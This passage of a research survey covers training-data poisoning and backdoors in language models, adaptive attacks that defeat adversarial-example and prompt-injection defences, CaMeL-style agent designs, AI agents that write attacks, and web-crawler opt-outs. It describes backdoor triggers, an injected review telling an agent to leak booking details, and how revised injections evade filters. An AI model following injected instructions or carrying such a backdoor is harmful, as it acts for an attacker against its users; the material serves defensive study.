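Perplexity filters look for text that a clean language model predicts poorly. One version ranks whole examples and removes those with the highest perplexity. Another removes part of an example and checks whether perplexity falls sharply, which would suggest that the removed part was a trigger. Either should find a random string of characters, and would probably also catch the gibberish documents of the 2025 experiment. But *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) tested both versions on poison written in normal language, and neither worked.

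### Checking where a file came from

Provenance checks are based on who could have changed a file rather than on its content. Hashes are the strictest kind. For general web text, Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find recent additions.

They did not measure how well these ideas work, but their test of automated advertisements gives some indication. Advertisers also place text on other people's pages, but the stored copies contained only an empty space where each advertisement would appear, so none of the advertising text reached the training data. Reliably removing comments should keep out poison placed in them, whatever its language, though the operator would also lose useful discussions.

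An attacker can get around provenance checks by posting somewhere the operator trusts. An expired domain can change hands while keeping its address, and a malicious edit to a respected encyclopedia looks like the rest of the article. Provenance checks make poisoning harder and reduce how much text needs closer inspection, but they cannot replace that inspection unless the operator trains only on sources with strict controls.

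### How much a filter has to catch

If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, the operator needs to know how many a filter leaves behind. In the 2025 experiment, 100 documents were too few for the attack to work. To reduce 500 poisoned documents to 100, a filter has to catch 80 per cent of them. The figure rises to 98 per cent for 5,000 documents and 99.8 per cent for 50,000. Hu and colleagues therefore say that filters need to find nearly all the poison.

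The operator can tolerate many false alarms. At 1,000 tokens per document, the largest training set in the 2025 experiment would contain 260 million documents, and a filter that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of them would discard 2.6 million. That is too many to check by hand, but losing a random 1 per cent of the text would hardly hurt the model. The operator can therefore reject anything slightly suspicious, provided this does not remove most of the material on a rare subject or in a small language.

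Partition aggregation works without finding the poison, but it is impractical for large language models. Most operators must therefore combine filters, and several weak ones can help if they make different mistakes. Three filters that each miss 30 per cent of the poison would together miss 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, if their errors were independent. Poison written in ordinary language may well get past all of them for the same reason, so the real figure could be much higher.

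### Cleaning the model after training

An operator who discovers poison only after training can continue training the model on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that this slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poison had been mixed into the training data, but they had too few cases to explain why.

In the agent experiment, further clean training had almost no effect. The largest model's success rate was 92.0 per cent after the first stage of clean training and 92.7 per cent after the last. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* also tested blending the parameters of a poisoned model with those of a clean one, then fine-tuning the result on clean data, but this did not easily remove the backdoor either.

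Training a new model without the poison is much more reliable. The models that Hu and colleagues trained on unpoisoned text never ran the attacker's command, even when the trigger was present. However, an operator who retrains on filtered data will still include any poison the filter missed.

### Scanning the same files again next year

An operator who keeps the training data can search it again when somebody invents a better detector, but a data owner cannot change copies that have already been scraped. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for a similar reason, since the attacker must choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model.

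The argument about retroactive training applies here with the roles reversed. A poisoned file stays hidden only until a detector catches it, and the attacker could not have tested it against detectors developed after he planted it.

*GradSentry* (2026) is a detector that an operator might run on stored data. Many older detectors compare examples with each other and look for a separate group. GradSentry instead examines the change that a single example would make to the model's parameters during training, and measures how evenly that change is spread over different directions. The change tends to be more evenly spread for poisoned examples. Because GradSentry scores each example alone, it might catch poison designed not to form a group, although attackers can try to design new poison that fools it too.

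Using many detectors increases the number of clean files wrongly rejected. If each detector wrongly rejects 1 per cent of clean files, ten independent ones would reject about 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Scanning can also require a lot of computation, because calculating how an example would change a model takes about as much as training on that example once. That is practical for a few thousand fine-tuning examples, but for a whole pretraining collection the operator would probably have to run the scan with a much smaller model.

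The operator also needs the exact files used in training, not just a list of web addresses, because the pages may have changed since. Even a perfect scan of those files would not reveal a backdoor that a supplier planted directly in a model, such as the undetectable ones described earlier.

### The cost of retraining, and copies already in use

Finding the poison does not repair a model that has already learned from it. Graf and colleagues point out that the remedy may be to retrain from scratch. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model took about nine hours to train on four servers. Training computation grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, and developers usually increase both. A model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much text, would need about 10,000 times the computation. That would take about ten years on the same four servers, or just under four days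 on 4,000 such servers if the work divided perfectly. The developer would then have to repeat the later training and the safety tests.

An operator who saved copies of the model during training might be able to restart from one of them. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, a copy saved 40 per cent of the way through will have been trained on about 100 of them, which was too few to plant a backdoor in the 2025 experiment. The operator could remove the other 150 and continue training. Souly and colleagues did not test this, and it would save less than half the computing needed to retrain from scratch.

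Operators are therefore unlikely to retrain a large model every time a new detector flags a few hundred documents. They are more likely to clean the data for the next model they already plan to train. In the meantime, people keep using the poisoned model, so later detection may not matter to an attacker who needs the backdoor for only a few months.

Retraining also does not fix copies that others have downloaded. Thousands of operators may have fine-tuned a published model, and the agent experiment suggests that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning. These operators usually do not have the original training data, so they cannot scan it. The developer can replace a model on its own servers for everyone at once, but each downloaded copy stays in use until its owner learns of the problem and decides to switch.

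## Input defences tested by attacks designed against them

An operator can scan stored training data again years later, but must respond to an input straight away. The operator therefore has to choose an input defence in advance, and an attacker can study it before sending anything. Researchers have tested such defences by designing attacks against them, first on image classifiers and later on language models.

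### How researchers attack a known defence

The fullest description of the procedure comes from Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They treated each published defence as follows:

1. They read the paper and the code, looking for reasons why the developers' own tests might have missed a successful attack.
2. They designed a loss that rises as the defended model gets closer to a mistake.
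3. They searched for changes to the picture that raise this loss, and revised the loss or the search if the attack failed.
4. They compared the remaining accuracy with the accuracy the developers had claimed.

The attacks stayed within the developers' limit on the size of changes to the input. The developers had also claimed that their defences worked even if the attacker had the model's parameters, so any further drop in accuracy came from a better attack.

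Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), add that when a defence is tested with several attacks, it should be counted as failing on a picture if any of them succeeds. Suppose one attack fools a model on the first 50 of 100 pictures and another fools it on the other 50. Each attack alone leaves the model with 50 per cent accuracy, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on all 100.

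### The record for image classifiers

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. One way to bypass a detector is to perturb an input until the model's internal features for it match those for a genuine picture from another category. Fawkes uses much the same method to protect face photographs.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested several combinations of detectors and found them hardly more resistant to attack than their individual parts. An attacker can search for one picture that passes all the detectors at once. Several weak filters can work well together on poison already in a stored dataset, because the attacker can no longer change it.

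The 2018 study by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defences that hid gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly, and most attacks follow it step by step to find adversarial examples. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing those examples, so the usual search fails even though the model is no harder to fool.

A later defence called k-Winners-Take-All deliberately makes the gradient of the loss a poor guide for attackers. After each layer, it keeps only the k largest values and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can alter which values are kept and make the loss jump. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same attacks on every model, measured 18.5 per cent accuracy for the defence on perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures. Further attempts, mostly with a random search that needs no gradient,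 cut this to 7.4 per cent. An attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for the defence cut accuracy to 0.16 per cent on a different model that used it.

Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they studied, including this one. They chose the defences from three leading conferences to represent different ideas and reported every result, so they did not just pick easy cases. Most of the defences added no robustness. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later studies showed to be ineffective. Their tally includes the ten detectors from 2017, these thirteen defences and nine from a 2022 study of defences that adjust themselves during inference.

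According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, but some of these tests were flawed. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Other developers used a loss that did not properly measure the attack's success, so even the picture that maximised it could be one the model still classified correctly.

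### Why adversarial training lasted

Adversarial training, which also defeats many unlearnable examples, has lasted much better. It is a min-max problem. Before each update, the program searches for a new perturbation that maximises the loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss under that perturbation. If each search takes ten steps, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

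Adversarial training has no extra component for an attacker to bypass. If the loss is low for the most damaging δ within the limit, it is at least as low for every other δ within the limit, however an attacker finds it. This argument does not prove that the model is robust, because the program finds a damaging perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, and it searches only around the training pictures. A weak search can leave the model exposed to stronger attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that, for this reason, several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

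The table shows the RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. The last row gives the top model on the leaderboard as of April 2026. The leaderboard had no entries newer than 2024, so a better model may exist that nobody has submitted.

| Model | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, as published at a 2018 conference | 87.1% | 44.0% |
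| Best model of late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best model in April 2026 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2018 model still gets 44 per cent right after years of newer attacks, while many later defences score close to zero. An attacker can still change even the best model's answer on about a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise get right (20 of 93.7 percentage points). On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the best result is about 43 per cent.

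Additions to adversarially trained models often seem more effective than they are. MeanSparse, an operation added to the top model, seemed to raise its accuracy under attack to 75.3 per cent, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced this to 73.1 per cent, slightly below the model's score without the addition. The accuracy of another model, built by adding a different component to an existing network, fell from 71.3 to 64.2 per cent when evaluators attacked it with perturbations computed on the original network.

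The top model was trained on 300 million synthetic pictures, compared with the 50,000 real ones in CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, its developers, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), measured how robustness grows with model size and the amount and quality of data. They predict from these trends that robustness will level off at about 90 per cent, and they consider it impractical to get much further by adding computation and data. They estimate that people's accuracy would also level off near 90 per cent, because some perturbations change these tiny pictures so much that the original label no longer fits. If so, part of the remaining gap comes from the test and not from the models. The prediction assumes that developers keep using similar methods, so a new kind of training could make it wrong.

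Adversarial training also protects only against the kind of change used in training. A rotated road sign or a larger perturbation may still fool the model. Unlike randomised smoothing, it provides no certificate, so a better attack could lower any of the figures in the table.

### Purification as an input defence

An operator can also purify each picture before passing it to the model. This method worked well for the trainers in the tests on protected artworks, but they chose a purifier after the illustrator's perturbation was fixed. The operator's position is harder because an attacker can study the purifier before choosing a perturbation.

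The attacker then treats the purifier and the model as a single system and looks for a change to the picture that still fools the model after purification. Some purifiers include steps that have no usable gradient, such as rounding. The 2018 study got around this by running the real purifier to get the model's output, but computing the gradient as if the purifier had returned the picture unchanged. This rough approximation often works because a good purifier leaves a picture looking much the same.

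Adding random noise to the purifier does not solve the problem either. If the operator draws new random numbers for every input, an attacker cannot know them in advance, but can average the gradient over many draws to find a perturbation that works for most of them. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated, removed random pixels and reconstructed them from the rest.

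Given these results, an operator should not treat a purifier's success against old perturbations, including those in protected artworks, as evidence that it will stop an attacker who knows about it. The results do not rule out a purifier that works against such an attacker.

### Instructions hidden in data

A language model receives its user's request and the material it works on as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. This is especially dangerous when the model is an agent that can send messages, make payments and change files. For example, a user asks an agent to compare hotels, and one of the reviews tells it to forward the user's booking details to a stranger.

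Many defences try to recognise the attack, such as filters that look for text resembling an instruction and either remove it or block the whole input. Other defences mark which text comes from outside, or repeat the user's request after it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that twelve published defences for language models failed against attacks adapted to them. In the original tests of most of these defences, almost no attacks had succeeded.

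*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models. It first tested them with a fixed, handwritten attack from AgentDojo, an existing test. A language model then revised the injected text six times for each attack goal, using only the success rates of earlier versions. This attacker had no information about which defence was in place and could not see inside the target model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model.

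| Defence | Fixed attack | Revised attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (restricts the agent's actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard appeared to work perfectly until the attack text changed. An attacker with more attempts or more knowledge would presumably succeed more often, so the success rates for the changed text are not an upper limit. Results also depend on the model. The fixed attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3 per cent of the time without any defence, so a low success rate on that model is little evidence that the filter works.

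Filters also block harmless material. With PIGuard or ProtectAI in place, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks on every model, even when nobody was attacking.

Attacks succeed much more often when the user's request is less precise. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" fully specifies the task, while "do everything on my to-do list" makes the agent take its instructions from the list. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the revised attack succeeded in 17 per cent of fully specified tasks and 54 per cent of tasks that relied on outside instructions. An item that an attacker adds to a to-do list does not have to look like an attack, because all the other items are instructions too. A better filter may not help much, since the text alone does not show who added the item.

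### Designs that limit what untrusted data can cause

Another group of defences restricts what an agent can do with text from outside, whatever it contains, so these defences do not need to recognise the attack. The best known is CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains that one model plans the task and the other reads untrusted text.

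Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file. CaMeL would handle it roughly like this:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that opens the file, extracts the amount and the payee, and makes the payment.
2. An ordinary program, called the interpreter, runs the plan and opens the file.
3. The reading model extracts the amount and the payee. It has no access to tools, so it cannot pay anyone or send anything.
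4. The interpreter stores both values with labels recording where they came from and who may read them.
5. Before it makes the payment, the interpreter checks these labels against the operator's rules.

If the file also contains an instruction to email the user's contacts to a stranger, the system won't send the email, because the plan has no step for doing so. The file could still contain a false account number, so the labels matter. A rule might use them to block payments to an account named in a file unless the user confirms it.

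*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox, which only limits the programs and connections an agent can use. If a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can make the agent send out private data. CaMeL can allow the same email tool but refuse to send data to someone who isn't permitted to read it.

In the tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. DRIFT, which restricts an agent to actions that fit the user's request, lowered the completion rate by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Two other restrictive designs, Progent and ROPE, lowered it by at most 7 points. ROPE's result needs independent confirmation because several of the researchers who ran the tests also developed ROPE. With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE in place, attacks succeeded in at most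 11 per cent of cases, even on vaguely worded tasks.

CaMeL's rules may cause most of its loss of usefulness. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the label checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completed. An operator may be tempted to leave the checks off. CaMeL would then still prevent injected instructions from adding steps, but it would not stop false data from reaching a payment.

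Some of CaMeL's drawbacks are easier to avoid. An ordinary agent can see a tool's output before deciding how to read it, but CaMeL's planning model has to write the code that reads the output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that the system needed full descriptions of each tool's output format to be reasonably useful. These descriptions only have to be written once for each set of tools.

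Tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text are a more basic problem. If the user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, a planning model that cannot read the list cannot plan the steps. The system can then either refuse part of the task or let the list's contents partly determine what the agent does, which would also give an attacker who can edit the list some control over the agent.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen face this problem constantly, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for everything it expected to happen. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. With the strongest models, the system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance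 of ordinary agents.

An attacker could not add new actions to these plans but could still influence which branch the agent took. For example, a plan might include a step for closing cookie notices, and an advertisement could imitate one. The reading model then identifies the advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it. Labels are little help here because "click" can mean almost anything, depending on what the screen shows. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's code and using a second model, but they regard any such check as probabilistic.

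Mistakes in the tracking can also weaken the protection. CaMeL labels a value as secret if a step that depends on secret information changes the value, but not if the program skips that step. Garby and colleagues show that a program can exploit this to reveal whether a bank balance is above a certain amount. An attacker would need to get the planning model to write such a program, which is difficult when that model never reads the attacker's text.

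Garby and colleagues built a system that closes such gaps. Using software that checks every step of the proof, they proved that untrusted or secret values cannot influence anything they are not allowed to influence, except whether the program finishes. Their agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 test runs, while completing about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its label checks.

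Like a certificate for pictures, this guarantee does not depend on how the attacker writes the text, so it also covers injections nobody has thought of yet. It does depend on correct labels and sensible rules, and operators can override a label when they need to. An attacker would therefore look for a wrong label or a careless override, which operators can check for in advance. They could not check a filter as fully, because nobody can list every sentence it might miss.

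### Attacks built by AI systems

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own analysis. If that were still true, the number of experts would limit how quickly defences could be broken. *AutoAdvExBench* tested this claim by giving AI agents the code of published image defences and asking them to write a working attack. The test includes 51 defences in their original research code and 24 rewritten as teaching exercises. An agent succeeds if it reduces a defended model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

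In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent defeated 11 of the 51 original defences. It had to get through four stages, and Carlini and colleagues recorded where it failed:

| Stage | Original defences that reached it |
|---|---|
| Running the defended model | 31 |
| Obtaining a usable gradient | 22 |
| A working attack with one step | 13 |
| A working attack with many steps | 11 |

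The agent failed most often before the attack began, because it could not get 20 of the defences to run properly. No agent defeated any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, as they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. These failures reflect the agents' programming skill more than the strength of the defences, and they offer little lasting protection.

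In the final version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), several agents together defeated 37 per cent of the original defences and 87 per cent of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone defeated 30 per cent of the original defences, compared with 13 per cent for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models may have seen papers describing attacks on some of these defences during training, although giving the agents those papers directly hardly improved the March results. The tests also used simplified versions of some defences, so a successful attack does not always mean that the original would fail.

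All these figures come from models released by mid-2025, and current models would probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones in tests on language models.

Such attacks are also cheap. In the March 2025 tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At the higher price, trying all 75 defences would cost about $280, far less than paying an expert for the days or weeks the work might take. A new filter could therefore face a competent adaptive attack on the day its code appears, before any research team takes an interest.

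Developers can run the same agents before they release a defence, and *Claudini* recommends making this a minimum requirement. This should expose weak defences sooner, but later agents may still break a defence that withstands today's. Improvements in agents matter less for a guarantee that covers every attack within its limit. They matter most for data owners, who cannot update files that trainers have already scraped.

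### Repairing a filter after an attack

When an operator learns that attackers can get past a filter, it can replace the filter for everyone who uses the service, often within hours. The new filter protects every later input, but it cannot reverse a payment, recall an email or undo the leak of a document. Ma and colleagues point out that many of an agent's actions are irreversible, so a single hijacked step can do real harm.

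The total harm depends on how long the operator takes to find and fix the problem. Suppose 1,000 agents a day read a web page that contains an injection, and the filter misses it in a quarter of cases. If the fix takes three days, about 750 agents will have carried out the attacker's instruction before it is in place.

Operators can reduce this harm by limiting what an agent may do before a person has checked its actions. They can delay large payments, require confirmation before an agent sends private files, and keep old versions of documents so that users can undo changes. These measures make the agent slower or less convenient, and people who must confirm dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. But the measures still work when the filter fails, even if the operator did not foresee how an attack would get past it.

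## What happens in use: crawlers, blocking tools and poisoning incidents

A website can change its rules for crawlers as quickly as an operator can replace a filter. Refusing access also works against every learning method, including future ones, because no one can train a model on a picture they never received. Server logs and surveys show how often crawlers comply with a refusal and how many data owners can issue one.

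### Ways to turn a crawler away

The oldest method is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a website that lists crawlers by name and the pages each may visit. A website owner can ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from the whole site with two lines, "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /". An asterisk in place of the name applies the rule to every crawler. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a system of consent and payment for web access, points out that robots.txt is only a request, which nothing on the server enforces.

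With network-level blocking, the server refuses the request. It checks the name the visitor gives, its network address and sometimes its behaviour, then returns an error or a test. Many sites leave this to Cloudflare, a company that relays their traffic.

A proof-of-work gate makes each visitor do a small calculation. The server sends a random text, and a script in the visitor's browser looks for a number that, combined with the text, produces a hash starting with, say, four zeros. Each digit of the hash has 16 possible values, so this takes 16⁴, or about 65,500, attempts on average. A reader waits a fraction of a second. A crawler that solves a new puzzle for each of ten million pages needs about 655 billion attempts, which take only 18 hours on one processor core that computes ten million hashes a second.

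The calculation alone would therefore not deter a large company. The gate may still stop crawlers that do not run a page's scripts. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) saw no sign that the crawlers behind three AI companies' search services run scripts.

Decoy pages waste crawlers' time with generated filler. People never see the links to these pages, so a visitor that follows one is probably a crawler. With paid crawling, the server withholds the page until the crawler's company agrees to pay.

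| Control | What it needs from the crawler |
|---|---|
| robots.txt | Full cooperation |
| Blocking by name | An honest name |
| Blocking by address or behaviour | Nothing, but the site has to recognise the crawler |
| Proof-of-work gate | Nothing |
| Decoy pages | Nothing, but the crawler has to follow a hidden link |
| Paid crawling | Willingness to pay; the site has to recognise and block everyone else |

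### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

AI companies run training crawlers, which collect material for data sets, and fetchers, which retrieve a page when a chatbot's user asks about it. Some also run search crawlers that build an index.

For *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) set up two websites whose robots.txt files banned AI crawlers, and logged visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven obeyed the ban, including the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file but crawled anyway. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, visited once without reading the file.

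The researchers also asked chatbots to open the two sites in November 2024. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant obeyed the ban. Apps inside ChatGPT used 23 fetchers run by other companies, and 20 of these never requested robots.txt. Only one of the 23 read the file and obeyed it properly.

OpenAI's fetcher behaved differently two years later. Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues asked AI search services about pages on two of their own sites and recorded every request. OpenAI's fetcher never requested robots.txt, and the researchers could not trace any such request to xAI's. Anthropic's had read the file within the hour before 99.9 per cent of its page requests. Neither site banned any fetcher, so the test does not show whether Anthropic's would have obeyed a ban. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because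 a person starts each visit.

The 2024 test used ChatGPT itself and the 2026 test used OpenAI's service for programmers, which may explain some of the difference. But figures from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms, also suggest that ChatGPT-User often ignores bans. According to Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs robots.txt*, about 15 per cent of identified fetchers on European sites reached banned pages in the first half of 2026. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on roughly half of the sites that had banned them by name. TollBit has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt fails, but its count leaves out crawlers that hide their identity.

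An illustrator who mainly wants to keep her pictures out of training sets can therefore expect more from robots.txt than a newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of chatbot answers. In both cases, the company that runs the crawler can change its policy at any time.

### Crawlers that pass as people

Blocking a crawler by name doesn't work if the crawler uses a different name. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher identified itself as Safari or Chrome on a Mac. It sent a median of six requests per question, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks in total. Of 100 requests the researchers checked by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies, so a site that blocked data centres would have missed most of them.

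*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace such crawlers through the chatbots' answers. The researchers built 20 websites about invented people and companies and showed every visitor different details. One crawler might read that Alice comes from New York, and another that she comes from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later says Los Angeles, its information probably came from the second crawler's visit. The researchers required at least two matching details, and estimate that this would happen by chance about once in a million times.

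They questioned the chatbots in March and April 2026. Many of the details had gone to visitors posing as ordinary browsers, and some of these visitors kept changing their names. Other details had gone only to search engines' crawlers, including Google's. To keep its pages away from those chatbots, a site would have to stop appearing in the search engine's results.

Google and Apple create a similar problem for data owners who want to keep their data out of training, because each uses one crawler for both search and AI. Blocking that crawler at the network level stops both uses. Liu and colleagues note that an owner who wants to allow only search has to add a special entry to robots.txt, such as Google-Extended, and trust the company to honour it.

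Liu and colleagues also measured how many sites block crawlers at the network level. Their program visited the 10,000 most popular websites of October 2024, identifying itself first as Chrome and then as each of two Anthropic crawlers. About 14 per cent of the sites refused it only under the Anthropic names. Another 15 per cent refused it even as Chrome, so some sites can recognise automated visitors that give a false name, though they may have been looking for signs that the program made no attempt to hide.

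Cryptographic signatures would help sites recognise honest crawlers. In Cloudflare's version, Web Bot Auth, a crawler signs its requests with a secret key, so nobody else can impersonate it. A site could then admit only signed crawlers, but it would still have to distinguish unsigned crawlers from human readers, whose requests are also unsigned.

Lists of crawler names also go out of date. Cloudflare reports that GPTBot's share of AI crawler traffic rose from 5 to 30 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, while Bytespider's fell from 42 to 7 per cent. Meta's new crawler had reached 19 per cent by then, and a list last updated in May 2024 would not have included it. The illustrator who posted her pictures in the spring of 2023 could not have listed GPTBot, because OpenAI did not announce it until that August.

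### Copies that outlast a block

After two months, Seiden and colleagues took ten of their websites offline and added a complete ban on crawling to robots.txt on the other ten. They questioned the chatbots again one and two weeks later. Neither measure did much to stop the chatbots from repeating the sites' content, because the chatbot companies or the search engines had kept copies. Two weeks may be too short for an index to drop a page, so the sites might have disappeared from the answers later.

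Chen and colleagues observed this with individual copies. They put several secret codes on a page and asked a chatbot service for one, which made the service fetch the page. They then asked for a different code from another customer's account. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's services all answered correctly without fetching the page again, so they must have used the stored copy.

A website can use an instruction called Cache-Control to state how long others may reuse a copy of its content. The three services mostly ignored it. OpenAI's service reused a copy for about half an hour, and the other two did so for a day or more. In mid-October 2026, Anthropic's service started following the strictest setting, "no-store", on the researchers' own sites.

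This reuse weakens paid crawling, because a publisher who charges for each visit is paid once for a copy that may serve many customers. Publishers have good reason to want payment for answers, because people who saw an AI summary in their search results clicked on one of its sources in only 1 per cent of visits, according to *terms.txt*.

A chatbot's stored copy at least expires, unlike the copies of the illustrator's pictures in a trainer's data set.

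### How consent signals have changed

Website owners hardly mentioned AI in robots.txt before 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains used in large training sets. According to the summary of its results in *terms.txt*, restrictions on AI crawlers grew between April 2023 and April 2024 from almost none to cover over 5 per cent of all the text in those sets, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

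The growth then slowed among popular sites. Liu and colleagues followed about 40,000 of them until October 2024, by which time roughly one in ten banned at least one AI crawler completely. Among the largest sites, the share had started to fall slightly. In the 14 months after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 484 sites removed their restrictions on it, many of them owned by publishers that had sold OpenAI a licence. Another 79 sites had explicitly allowed GPTBot, including shops and popular right-wing misinformation sites.

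Later counts use different samples, so they do not continue the same trend. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5 per cent of the sites it examined banned Common Crawl's crawler, 6.5 per cent banned ChatGPT-User and 4 per cent banned Google's search crawler. Zyte, which sells scraping services, covered 8,419 robots.txt files in *State of Web Access 2026* (2026). It found that 64 per cent of newspapers banned at least one AI crawler by name, compared with 24 per cent of visual art sites.

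Website owners are divided over GPTBot, the best-known crawler. Cloudflare data of 28 September 2026, cited by TechnologyChecker, shows 1.6 bans on GPTBot for every explicit permission across 4,242 robots.txt files. For Bytespider the ratio was 3.8. We cannot tell from a ban why the owner wanted it. Some owners want to keep their work out of training altogether, and others may be waiting for an offer.

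### What artists know and can use

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, and 119 (59 per cent) had never heard of robots.txt. Over 97 per cent wanted some way to block crawlers. Of the 38 who had their own website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they did not know how. Nine of the 38 had no control over the file.

Many more had used Glaze, about 120 (71 per cent) of the 169 artists who had taken any action against AI. The real share among artists is probably lower, because the researchers recruited through artists' networks and two of the researchers had helped develop Glaze. Artists who join a survey about AI crawlers are also likely to care about the subject.

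The researchers then looked at 1,182 artists' websites. More than three-quarters were on one of eight hosting services. Only one of these, the paid version of Wix, let users edit robots.txt directly, and none of its artists had done so. Squarespace offered a single switch to disallow AI crawlers, and 17 per cent of its artists had turned it on. Carbonmade disallowed two AI crawlers on every site by default, so all of its artists had some protection, even if they didn't know what robots.txt was. Changing the default at a large host would probably help more artists than publishing guides to editing the file.

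TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025) puts downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at more than 8.8 million by June 2025, but this total does not show how many artists are protected. If updates count as downloads, someone who installed both programs and five updates of each accounts for twelve. The total also does not show how many people used the programs, how many pictures they treated, or whether unprotected copies were already online. Even an exact count of treated pictures would not measure protection, because people training models can remove the perturbations.

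### Opt-outs in European law and technical standards

In the European Union, a machine-readable refusal can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for computer analysis, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For online material, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of how to reserve it. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

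Neither text makes robots.txt the only valid format. The accompanying Code of Practice is more specific, and Liu and colleagues note that its draft already required signatories to follow robots.txt. But signing the code is voluntary and companies can comply in other ways, so what counts as a valid refusal is still open to dispute.

The directive allows people who copied a work lawfully to keep the copy as long as they need it for the analysis. A data owner who opts out today therefore has no clear right under that article to make a trainer delete pictures scraped earlier.

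The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, made robots.txt a formal standard in 2022. In 2025 it set up a working group on AI preferences to create a common vocabulary for stating what others may do with a file. A site could then permit search and refuse training without naming every crawler. The group missed its first target date, in August 2025. Late in 2026, Chen and colleagues wrote that there was still no rule covering everything an AI search service does with a page. A finished vocabulary would make refusals clearer and make it harder for a company to claim it had misunderstood them, but crawlers could ignore it just as they ignore robots.txt.

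### Poisoned pages and public campaigns

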